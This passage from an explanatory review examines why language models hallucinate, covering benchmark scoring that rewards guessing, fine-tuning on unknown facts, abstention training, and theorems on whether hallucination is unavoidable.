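*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that such curves can't show how the risk changes within a task. If some tasks are riskier than others, agents fail the risky ones early, and the tasks still running are safer on average. The overall risk then appears to fall even if the risk within each task is constant. The curves are therefore weak evidence that models become more reliable as they go on, but they show that success on long tasks needn't fall as fast as it would under a single constant error rate.

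For facts missing from the training data, though, accuracy falls exponentially with the number of facts the model has to guess. A model that guesses two strangers' birthdays gets both right about once in 133,000 attempts, and each additional stranger divides its chances by 365.

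## Why the errors persist after further training

When a user asks for a birthday that the training data don't contain, a model can avoid an error only by abstaining. A base model sees few examples of abstaining, but developers can supply more in post-training. They can also correct popular misconceptions that the model copied from its corpus. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several methods correct such misconceptions, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgements of sample answers determine the reward.

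Post-training is much less useful for adding missing facts, because an instruction-tuning set is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus and can contain only a few of them. Teaching a model new facts at this stage can also make it forget old ones.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They asked the model a large set of factual questions, each many times, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

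The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy was usually best after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, and its accuracy had dropped. Across the mixtures, test accuracy in percent was roughly

36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model had learned, each divided by the size of the fine-tuning set. The model also lost facts that it had known well. When it trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on well-known ones was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

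*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in newer open models. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the fine-tuning set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the fine-tuning set contained only known facts.

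The loss is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, which reduced the drop to about 2 points while the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Standard fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-tuning set, caused a smaller drop even without the penalty. It left accuracy 2.6 points below the starting model and 7.4 points below the best accuracy that any run reached.

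Errors may persist because new facts use up limited memory, or because fine-tuning teaches a general habit of answering, whether or not the model has learned the answer. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on facts about invented entities. When the entities had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" for a city, the model forgot more old facts as the number of new ones grew. When they had random identifiers, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Limited memory or a habit of answering should have caused forgetting in both cases, so the main cause seems to be interference between similar names.

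Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of facts in the fine-tuning set also affects accuracy. They used invented people with four details each, such as university and birth year. When all the fine-tuning examples for one kind of detail were unknown to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Even a few unknown examples did serious harm if the set had no known examples of the same kind. The damage appeared after only three passes through the data, so stopping early isn't always enough to prevent it. In the affected models, attention to the person's name in the question was weaker. Training on a small number of known facts near the end repaired much of the damage.

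All of these errors concern facts the model had already learned, so they show how post-training can add errors but don't explain why models still guess at facts they never learned.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because of the way developers test models. On most tests, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

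The general proof assumes that the set of possible responses is finite, that one of them must be right, and that abstaining never counts as right. At least one response then has a positive probability of being right, so its expected score is higher than that of any abstention. The last assumption doesn't hold for every test. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell.

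In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But even on WildBench, "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a "fair" answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

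Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and abstaining matters less for some than for others. IFEval, for instance, checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas, which requires little factual knowledge. The survey is better evidence about tests of knowledge and reasoning. Language models also do some of the grading in four of the ten benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. But automatic grading can work well when the grader has reliable facts to compare with. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, tested 29 models on his own biography and found that the best graders detected false statements with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

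The SimpleQA test shows how much the choice of score matters. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), which introduced it, separates wrong answers from unattempted questions and describes the ideal model as one that attempts only questions it is confident about. Kalai and colleagues compared the SimpleQA results of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
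|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting 0.1 points for each error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini scored 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often.

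### Penalties and open rubrics

A penalty for errors can make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L. Answering then earns p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L)

If the tester wants the model to answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty has to be

L = t/(1 − t)

This gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The preprint mistakenly lists the penalty for 75% as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of 67%. The tester can instead give 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and nothing for an error. This leads to the same decisions, because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores used in the penalty version.

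India's engineering entrance exam has penalized wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to mainstream benchmarks and stating them in each question, which they call an open rubric. If a test doesn't state the penalty, its size determines whether a cautious model outscores a bold one. If the test does state it, the best strategy on every question is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds the threshold set by the penalty.

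A model could follow an open rubric's stated penalties perfectly on a test and still guess too often in ordinary conversation, because users rarely say how confident they want it to be. The Nature version acknowledges this drawback.

### The SimpleQA experiment

For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would favour a simple method of reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. In February 2026, they ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without this check. The table shows average scores per question, first without the check and then with it.

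| Model | No rubric, penalty 0 | No rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

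The check lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model. But it also cut the number of errors by about two-thirds for three models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that removes many errors. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

Part of this contrast comes from a change in the method. At a penalty of 0, the open rubric instructs the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. The small gains in the third column come from this prompt. The second column also shows that a penalty of 1 makes the check worthwhile even without a stated rubric. Stating the rubric lets models adjust to it. Without the check, stating the penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05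 to 0.18.

The models adjusted too little to higher penalties. When the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score means that less than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and less than 90% at a penalty of 9.

### Whether scoring is the cause

The experiment shows which methods a given score would favour, but it involved no training. Scores can explain why hallucinations persist only if they also influence how developers train and select models. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms. Their evidence is that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the surveyed benchmarks when they release models. This makes the influence plausible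 but doesn't show what the developers would have done under different scoring. In OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues themselves write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on a small scale. They trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on factual questions from the Natural Questions collection and varied the training method. The table gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on test questions from the same collection.

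| Further training | Llama: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 23.0% / 44.5% / 32.5% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 40.0% / 60.0% / 0% | 30.1% / 69.9% / 0% |
| Reward of 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0% | 37.0% / 63.0% / 0% |
| Reward of 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 11.9% / 5.1% / 83.0% |

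Rewarding only right answers eliminated abstentions, as the scoring argument predicts. Qwen's error rate rose by 18.5 percentage points, but Llama gave many more right answers, so its error rate fell by 11.6 points. Both models also became more accurate on a separate set of biomedical questions, so the training probably helped them use facts they had already stored.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which involves no scores, also eliminated abstentions. Every question in its examples was paired with an answer, so the models learned to always answer. A chatbot that never abstains may therefore have learned this from its fine-tuning examples rather than from right-or-wrong rewards. The two causes are hard to separate in commercial models, because a developer who wants high accuracy has a reason to choose examples that always include an answer.

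Developers also release models that give up some accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, although the newer model abstained on more than half of the SimpleQA questions and was slightly less accurate. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. Leaderboard pressure hasn't prevented these choices, though it may have made them less common.

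Guessing also has an advantage unrelated to leaderboards. No model can tell exactly which of its answers are right, so a more cautious model withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones. For every 100 questions, the consistency check removed about 19 of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and 10 of its right answers. Someone who can easily verify an answer might prefer the version without the check. The check also takes more computation because it requires two answers and a comparison for each question. Better scoring would give developers credit for avoiding errors, but it wouldn't remove these drawbacks.

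### Training models to abstain

A penalty for errors can lead a model to abstain on every question. In the reinforcement learning method that Gao and colleagues used, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and training favours those with above-average rewards. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions earn the highest rewards. Once the model abstains every time, all the responses in a group earn the same reward and the model stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also addresses this kind of collapse.

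Gao and colleagues avoid the collapse by rewarding an abstention only when none of the responses in the group is right, and penalising it like an error otherwise. They also begin with a stage in which only right answers earn a reward on part of the data. The method cut Llama's error rate on Natural Questions from 55.3% to 16.7% and raised its accuracy from 38.7% to 42.7%. However, Llama reached 56.3% accuracy when trained with rewards only for right answers, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would still choose the version that always guesses.

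The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an abstention the same reward as a right answer. By the threshold rule, this corresponds to t = 1, so a model that only maximised its reward would always abstain. In practice, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and lost less than 15% of its right answers. The paper attributes this to training that changed the model's behaviour as little as possible, so it kept answering where it was confident.

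A model can also learn to abstain on questions it could answer correctly. Gao and colleagues tested an older method that fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" on questions it had answered inconsistently. After this training on Natural Questions, Llama abstained on 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions in ARC-Challenge, another test, although it had originally answered 81.7% of them correctly.

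Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to make better use of its internal signals for known and unknown questions. They asked each question ten times and counted it as known if at least seven answers were right and as unknown if at least seven were wrong. They adjusted a single layer so that its activity differed more between the two groups. This reduced the share of unknown questions that the model tried to answer by about 30–40%. Refusals on known questions hardly changed, but accuracy on the known questions in PopQA fell from 91.1% to 85.1%. The labels leave out questions the model gets right about half the time, for which deciding whether to abstain is hardest.

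### Retrieval and search

Search can supply facts the model never learned. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model only has to find the answer in them. Kalai and colleagues note that some models reach nearly 100% accuracy on SimpleQA, presumably with the help of search. Search works well on this test because every question has a short answer already on record.

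When a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess. The model then has to detect that the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer, and the instruction-tuned models that Nguyen and colleagues tested often failed to do this. Search also does little to prevent errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

### Error rates in 2026

In the SimpleQA experiment, subtracting each model's score at a penalty of 1 from its score at a penalty of 0 also gives its error rate under ordinary conditions, with no rubric and no consistency check. Because the published scores are rounded, the result may be off by about a percentage point.

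| Model, February 2026 | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 abstained far more often than GPT-5, but when it answered, it was wrong almost as often. Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained, but it had the lowest error rate because it answered more questions correctly.

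For a newer model, the blog Live in the Future reports results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On its AA-Omniscience test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy recorded up to then, at 57%, and a "hallucination rate" of nearly 90%. Both figures can be correct only if the hallucination rate excludes the questions the model answered correctly. If so, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to somewhat under 39% of all the questions and abstained on only a few.

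None of these figures measures how often models make errors in everyday use. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page about a revised version of the test, the original questions were chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. In the revised version, 22% of the questions have a date as the answer and another 20% have a person's name.

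## What "unavoidable" means and how it can be escaped

People who call hallucinations unavoidable may mean any of four claims:

- A calibrated base model must make errors.
- A model that writes anything beyond its training data must make errors or leave out some valid text.
- For every model that a computer can run, there is some question that it gets wrong.
- The chatbots people use will always hallucinate.

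Nobody has proved the claim about chatbots. The other claims rest on theorems whose premises a real system may not meet. For calibrated base models, the lower bound on the error rate err guarantees errors only if errors far outnumber valid responses and the model's probabilities can't separate the two. The bound doesn't show that a post-trained model must err, because post-training can widen the calibration gap.

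### Generation in the limit

The most optimistic theorem about generating new text comes from *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), which describes generation as a game between a program and an adversary. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences, and the program knows a list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string in K eventually appears. After each string, the program must produce one that the adversary hasn't shown yet, and it is never told whether its string is in K. The program succeeds if, from some step on, all its strings are in K.

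Suppose the strings are whole numbers and the candidates are:

- all whole numbers, positive and negative;
- the numbers from 0 up;
- the numbers from −1 up;
- the numbers from −2 up, and so on.

The sets that start at 0, −1, −2 and so on each lie inside the next, and all of them lie inside the set of all whole numbers. The program can win by always naming a positive number larger than any it has seen, because that number belongs to every candidate set, including the one the adversary picked.

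No program can always work out which candidate the adversary picked. Suppose the adversary shows 0, 1, 2, and so on. At some point the program has to guess "from 0 up", because that may be the answer. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the program guesses "from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. Over the whole game the adversary shows every whole number, so K is the set of all whole numbers, and the program has guessed wrong infinitely often. The computer scientist Mark Gold proved the general impossibility result in 1967.

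Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable list of candidates, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The candidates may have no unseen string in common, so the program needs a more careful strategy. At step t, it takes the first t candidates and drops any that lack a string the adversary has shown. Among the rest, it finds the candidates that are contained in every remaining candidate before them on the list, and generates from the last of these.

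Suppose K is at position z on the list. The program drops any earlier candidate that lacks a string of K once the adversary shows that string. After all such candidates are gone, K lies inside every remaining candidate before it, so K passes the test. Any later candidate that passes must lie inside K. The program's strings are therefore all valid once those earlier candidates are gone and t is at least z. But the program can't detect when that has happened, and for infinite lists the theorem sets no limit on the number of errors before then.

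The strategy can also leave out much of K. Suppose K is the set of all integers and the adversary shows 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. From the second step on, the program never outputs a number below the smallest one shown so far. Its output is always valid, but at every step there are infinitely many valid numbers it cannot output.

### Validity and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a program could avoid invalid strings and still cover all of K. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered no for a large class of models. In their version of the game, the training examples are random draws from K. They set two requirements, which the model has to meet as the number of examples grows:

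- consistency: the probability that the model can produce any string outside K goes to zero;
- breadth: the probability that the model can produce every string of K that it hasn't seen goes to one.

No model that writes token by token can meet both requirements when the candidates cannot be identified from valid examples, which is true of most lists of interest. The result also applies to models that call other software, such as a code interpreter.

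The proof turns the model into a classifier, much as the Is-It-Valid reduction does. Suppose a token-by-token model can produce exactly the strings of K. A program can then check whether any given string is among the model's possible outputs, and so can sort all strings into valid and invalid. Gold had shown that a program with labelled examples of both kinds can identify K from any countable list. The model would therefore make K identifiable, which contradicts the assumption. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Charikar and Pabbaraju removed the restriction to particular types of model by constructing a list for which no generator achieves both.

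Kalavasis and colleagues found that, for models whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing, the conflict remains even under a weaker requirement that lets the model omit any finite number of valid strings.

However, these requirements do not depend on how probable each string is. A model that gives one false sentence a probability of 1 in 10³⁰ can produce a string outside K. As Kalai and Vempala observe, language models commonly give every string some positive probability, so they fail the consistency requirement. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about how often a real model errs.

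The conflict also disappears if the model learns from invalid strings that are labelled invalid. Someone who knows that −6 is not in K, for example, can rule out every candidate that contains it. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that labelled errors make consistency and breadth compatible for every countable list, and they see this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training. But the result assumes an unlimited supply of labels, and a model can learn little about an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from a single labelled error.

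The loss of variety needn't be severe, either. Kleinberg and Wei later measured coverage by putting the strings of K in a fixed order and taking the share of the first n that the program ever produces, as n grows. They found a program that makes only finitely many errors and still covers at least half of K, for every countable list. No program can guarantee more, because it isn't allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, which may make up the other half.

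### Games that allow a rate of errors

A program in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game must eventually stop making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, July 2026) lets the program keep making errors forever, as long as the share of steps with errors is at most β in the limit. A program that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but their share shrinks to zero, so it meets the requirement even for β = 0.

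Countable lists don't need this allowance, because the original program already succeeds on them. The new results are about uncountable lists, which are too large to number. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that:

- on some lists, a program succeeds with β = 0 but can't succeed with finitely many errors;
- for every β above 0 and up to 1, there is a list on which a program can reach an error rate of β but nothing lower;
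- on some lists, the adversary can stop any given program from ever producing a correct string.

For example, suppose there are infinitely many people and every combination of their birthdays is a candidate. When the program names a date for someone the adversary hasn't mentioned, the adversary can decide that this person was born on a different date and reveal that date.

Allowing more errors doesn't always increase coverage. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a list on which a program can stop making errors but covers a share of K that shrinks to zero. No program covers a larger share on that list, even if it is allowed to err at every step. They also show that, for every coverage from 0 to 1/2 and every β above 0, there is a list on which one program reaches both values and no program can improve on either.

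A program with a low error rate can also produce many different false statements. Suppose a program repeats one correct sentence in nine steps out of ten and writes a new falsehood in the tenth. Its error rate is 10%, but nearly all its distinct sentences are false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also studied programs that are not allowed to repeat a sentence, and found the same hierarchy of error rates.

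These proofs use lists built to have a particular minimum error rate. The theorems don't give a value of β for English text or for any existing model.

### Innovation

*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, May 2026) returns to models trained on a finite corpus and bounds their hallucination rate in terms of their innovation rate, the share of output that isn't in the training data. The proofs assume Kalai and Vempala's regularity condition, under which all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts.

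Das and Srivastava call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination because only one direction of the link is certain. Every statement in the corpus counts as a fact, so a model that hallucinates must have produced something outside the corpus. But a model that produces something outside the corpus may not be hallucinating, because the new statement may be true. Let k be the largest possible number of facts and u the number of possible statements missing from the corpus. At most k of these u statements are facts, so any particular one is a fact with probability at most k/u. A model that innovates at all therefore has a positive hallucination rate with probability at least 1 − k/u.

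The paper proves two lower bounds on that rate. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, for any γ between k/u and 1,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × [1 − k/(γu)]

and with a probability of at least 1 − k/u,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate / (k + 1)

The second bound comes from how a model can distribute its new output. If it spreads the output over many unseen statements, most of them are false because at most k can be true, and if it concentrates the output on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

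Suppose there are at most 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, and 30% of a model's output is new. With 99% confidence, the first bound puts the hallucination rate at 27% or more. At 99.9% confidence, the first bound falls to zero, but the second is still about 0.03%. Neither bound depends on calibration or the size of the corpus.

Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes vacuous, or uninformative, in two situations. Under the regularity condition alone, it subtracts a term that grows with the number of training documents N:

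k(N + 1)/(γu)

In the example, the bound guarantees nothing once the corpus has 1,000 documents, which might suggest that enough data could end hallucination. Kalai and Vempala remove N from the bound by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected probability in the source of the training text. This version still guarantees nothing if γ is below 2k/u, which is 0.2% in the example.

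Das and Srivastava avoid both problems by expressing their bounds in terms of the missing mass, but the resulting guarantee is weak. If the missing mass is 30%, a perfectly calibrated model in the example is guaranteed a hallucination rate of at least about 0.02%, at 99% confidence. This shows that errors remain possible in a large corpus, but not that they are common.

A fact here is any statement that the source of the training text can produce, so even a true sentence can count as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava tested the link between the innovation rate and hallucination on models that predict each word from the previous one to six words, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether each output could be a review, and the share they rejected closely followed the innovation rate. But these simple models often write nonsense when they depart from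 their data, whereas a modern model can write a new sentence that is true. Das and Srivastava say it's unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

### No free lunch

A related impossibility result does not assume calibration or regularity. In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) study a learner that must choose a model from a fixed set. They show that truthful training data may not be enough for the learner to avoid errors, even if the set contains only two models and one of them never errs.

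In their example, statements are numbers between 0 and 1. One model generates random numbers from the lower half of this range, and the other generates random numbers from the upper half. In one possible world, every number in the lower half is a fact, but the only facts in the upper half are a large, finite collection of scattered numbers. In the other world, the halves are swapped. Half of the training examples come from each half of the range. The scattered facts are so numerous that the sample is unlikely to contain any of them twice, so the data look the same in both worlds. Any rule the learner uses will, in at least one case, pick the wrong model more than a third of the time. That model's output is then entirely false, because a random number almost never matches one of the scattered facts.

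A learner that can choose any distribution can avoid errors by copying its training examples. To write anything new without errors, it needs to know something about the facts in advance. Wu and colleagues prove that a learner can avoid hallucination and still generalise if the set of facts belongs to a family with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of statements for which the family allows every combination of true and false.

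The VC dimension also shows why birthdays are harder than arithmetic. For m people with unrelated birthdays, it is m, because one can pick a date for each person and any combination of these m statements could be true. In the worst case, the amount of data needed grows with the VC dimension, so the theorem offers little help with many birthdays. But the rules of arithmetic, if known in advance, determine every sum. Wu and colleagues call their findings primarily conceptual and don't estimate an error rate for any real model.

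### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the broadest claim, which covers every computable model, whatever its architecture or training data. The paper defines hallucination in an imagined world where each question s has exactly one correct answer, f(s). A model hallucinates in this world if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

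The proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, filled in with the models' answers. The correct answer to question 1 is then chosen to contradict model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to contradict model 2's, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
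|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Correct answer, by construction | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. More training can't help, because the list includes each model at every stage of training. If questions can have more than two answers, Xu and colleagues can also make every model wrong infinitely often, by choosing a correct answer to question i that differs from the answers of the first i models. They cover any single computable model by applying the argument to a list of its training stages.

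But these correct answers exist only because someone chose them to contradict the models. The theorem doesn't show that a model must err on facts fixed beforehand, such as chemical symbols, and it doesn't give an error rate. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki and colleagues accept that hallucinations are inevitable but deny that this explains the errors of practical models. Under any fixed distribution of questions, some finite set makes up all but a millionth of the total probability. A model that answers those questions correctly has an error rate of at most one in a million, even if it is wrong about infinitely many others. The finite set could still be too large for any real model to learn.

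Xu and colleagues name some specific tasks that models with limited computing time must fail. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40 there are about a trillion strings, and the number doubles with each additional letter. A model that says the list is too long to write hasn't said anything false, but it still hallucinates under the formal definition, which counts any response other than the correct output f(s) as a hallucination.

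Their discussion is less strict than this definition. They write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not apply to models that can consult outside knowledge. Kalavasis and colleagues object that the definition requires a model to identify f exactly. This is a much stronger requirement than avoiding invalid output, and it makes impossibility much easier to prove.

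### A lookup table with a calculator

Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world, because the real world includes their formal world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats this conclusion, calling hallucination an innate limitation that developers should aim to reduce and manage rather than eliminate.

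Kalai and colleagues reply that a system without hallucinations is easy to build. It can look up answers in a fixed table of questions, use a calculator for arithmetic, and output "I don't know" for everything else. If the table is correct, the system never outputs a falsehood. It still counts as hallucinating under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, but only because that definition treats abstentions as errors.

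The innovation theorem also doesn't cover the calculator. The calculator can produce true sums that appear in no table, so the system innovates without hallucinating. The rules of arithmetic distinguish true sums from false ones, so the theorem's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts does not hold.

Such a system can't do most of what people use chatbots for. It can't summarise a document, write a story or answer a question that its table doesn't contain. It can't recognise a reworded question unless its developers add a component that matches questions by meaning, and that component can make mistakes. Someone also has to check the table and keep it up to date.

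The lookup table disproves the claim that every system must hallucinate, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot can avoid errors and remain useful. No theorem here settles whether one can, because a chatbot can abstain, search the web and run calculations, and each of these violates a premise of at least one proof. The accompanying table lists the main ways to escape these results and their drawbacks.

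| Escape | Premise it breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain when unsure | The model responds as its training text does, so δ is small | The model withholds some right answers, and it still errs when it fails to notice that it doesn't know |
| Repeat only known text | The model gives probability to statements outside its training data | It can't write anything new, and it repeats any errors in the text |
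| Narrow the output to safe topics | The model covers the full range of valid text | It can't help users who ask about anything else |
| Give up calibration without abstaining | δ is small | Errors may be as frequent as before, and the innovation bounds still apply if the model writes anything new |
| Consult an outside source | The model's only information comes from its training data | The source may be wrong or lack the answer, and the model must notice when it does |
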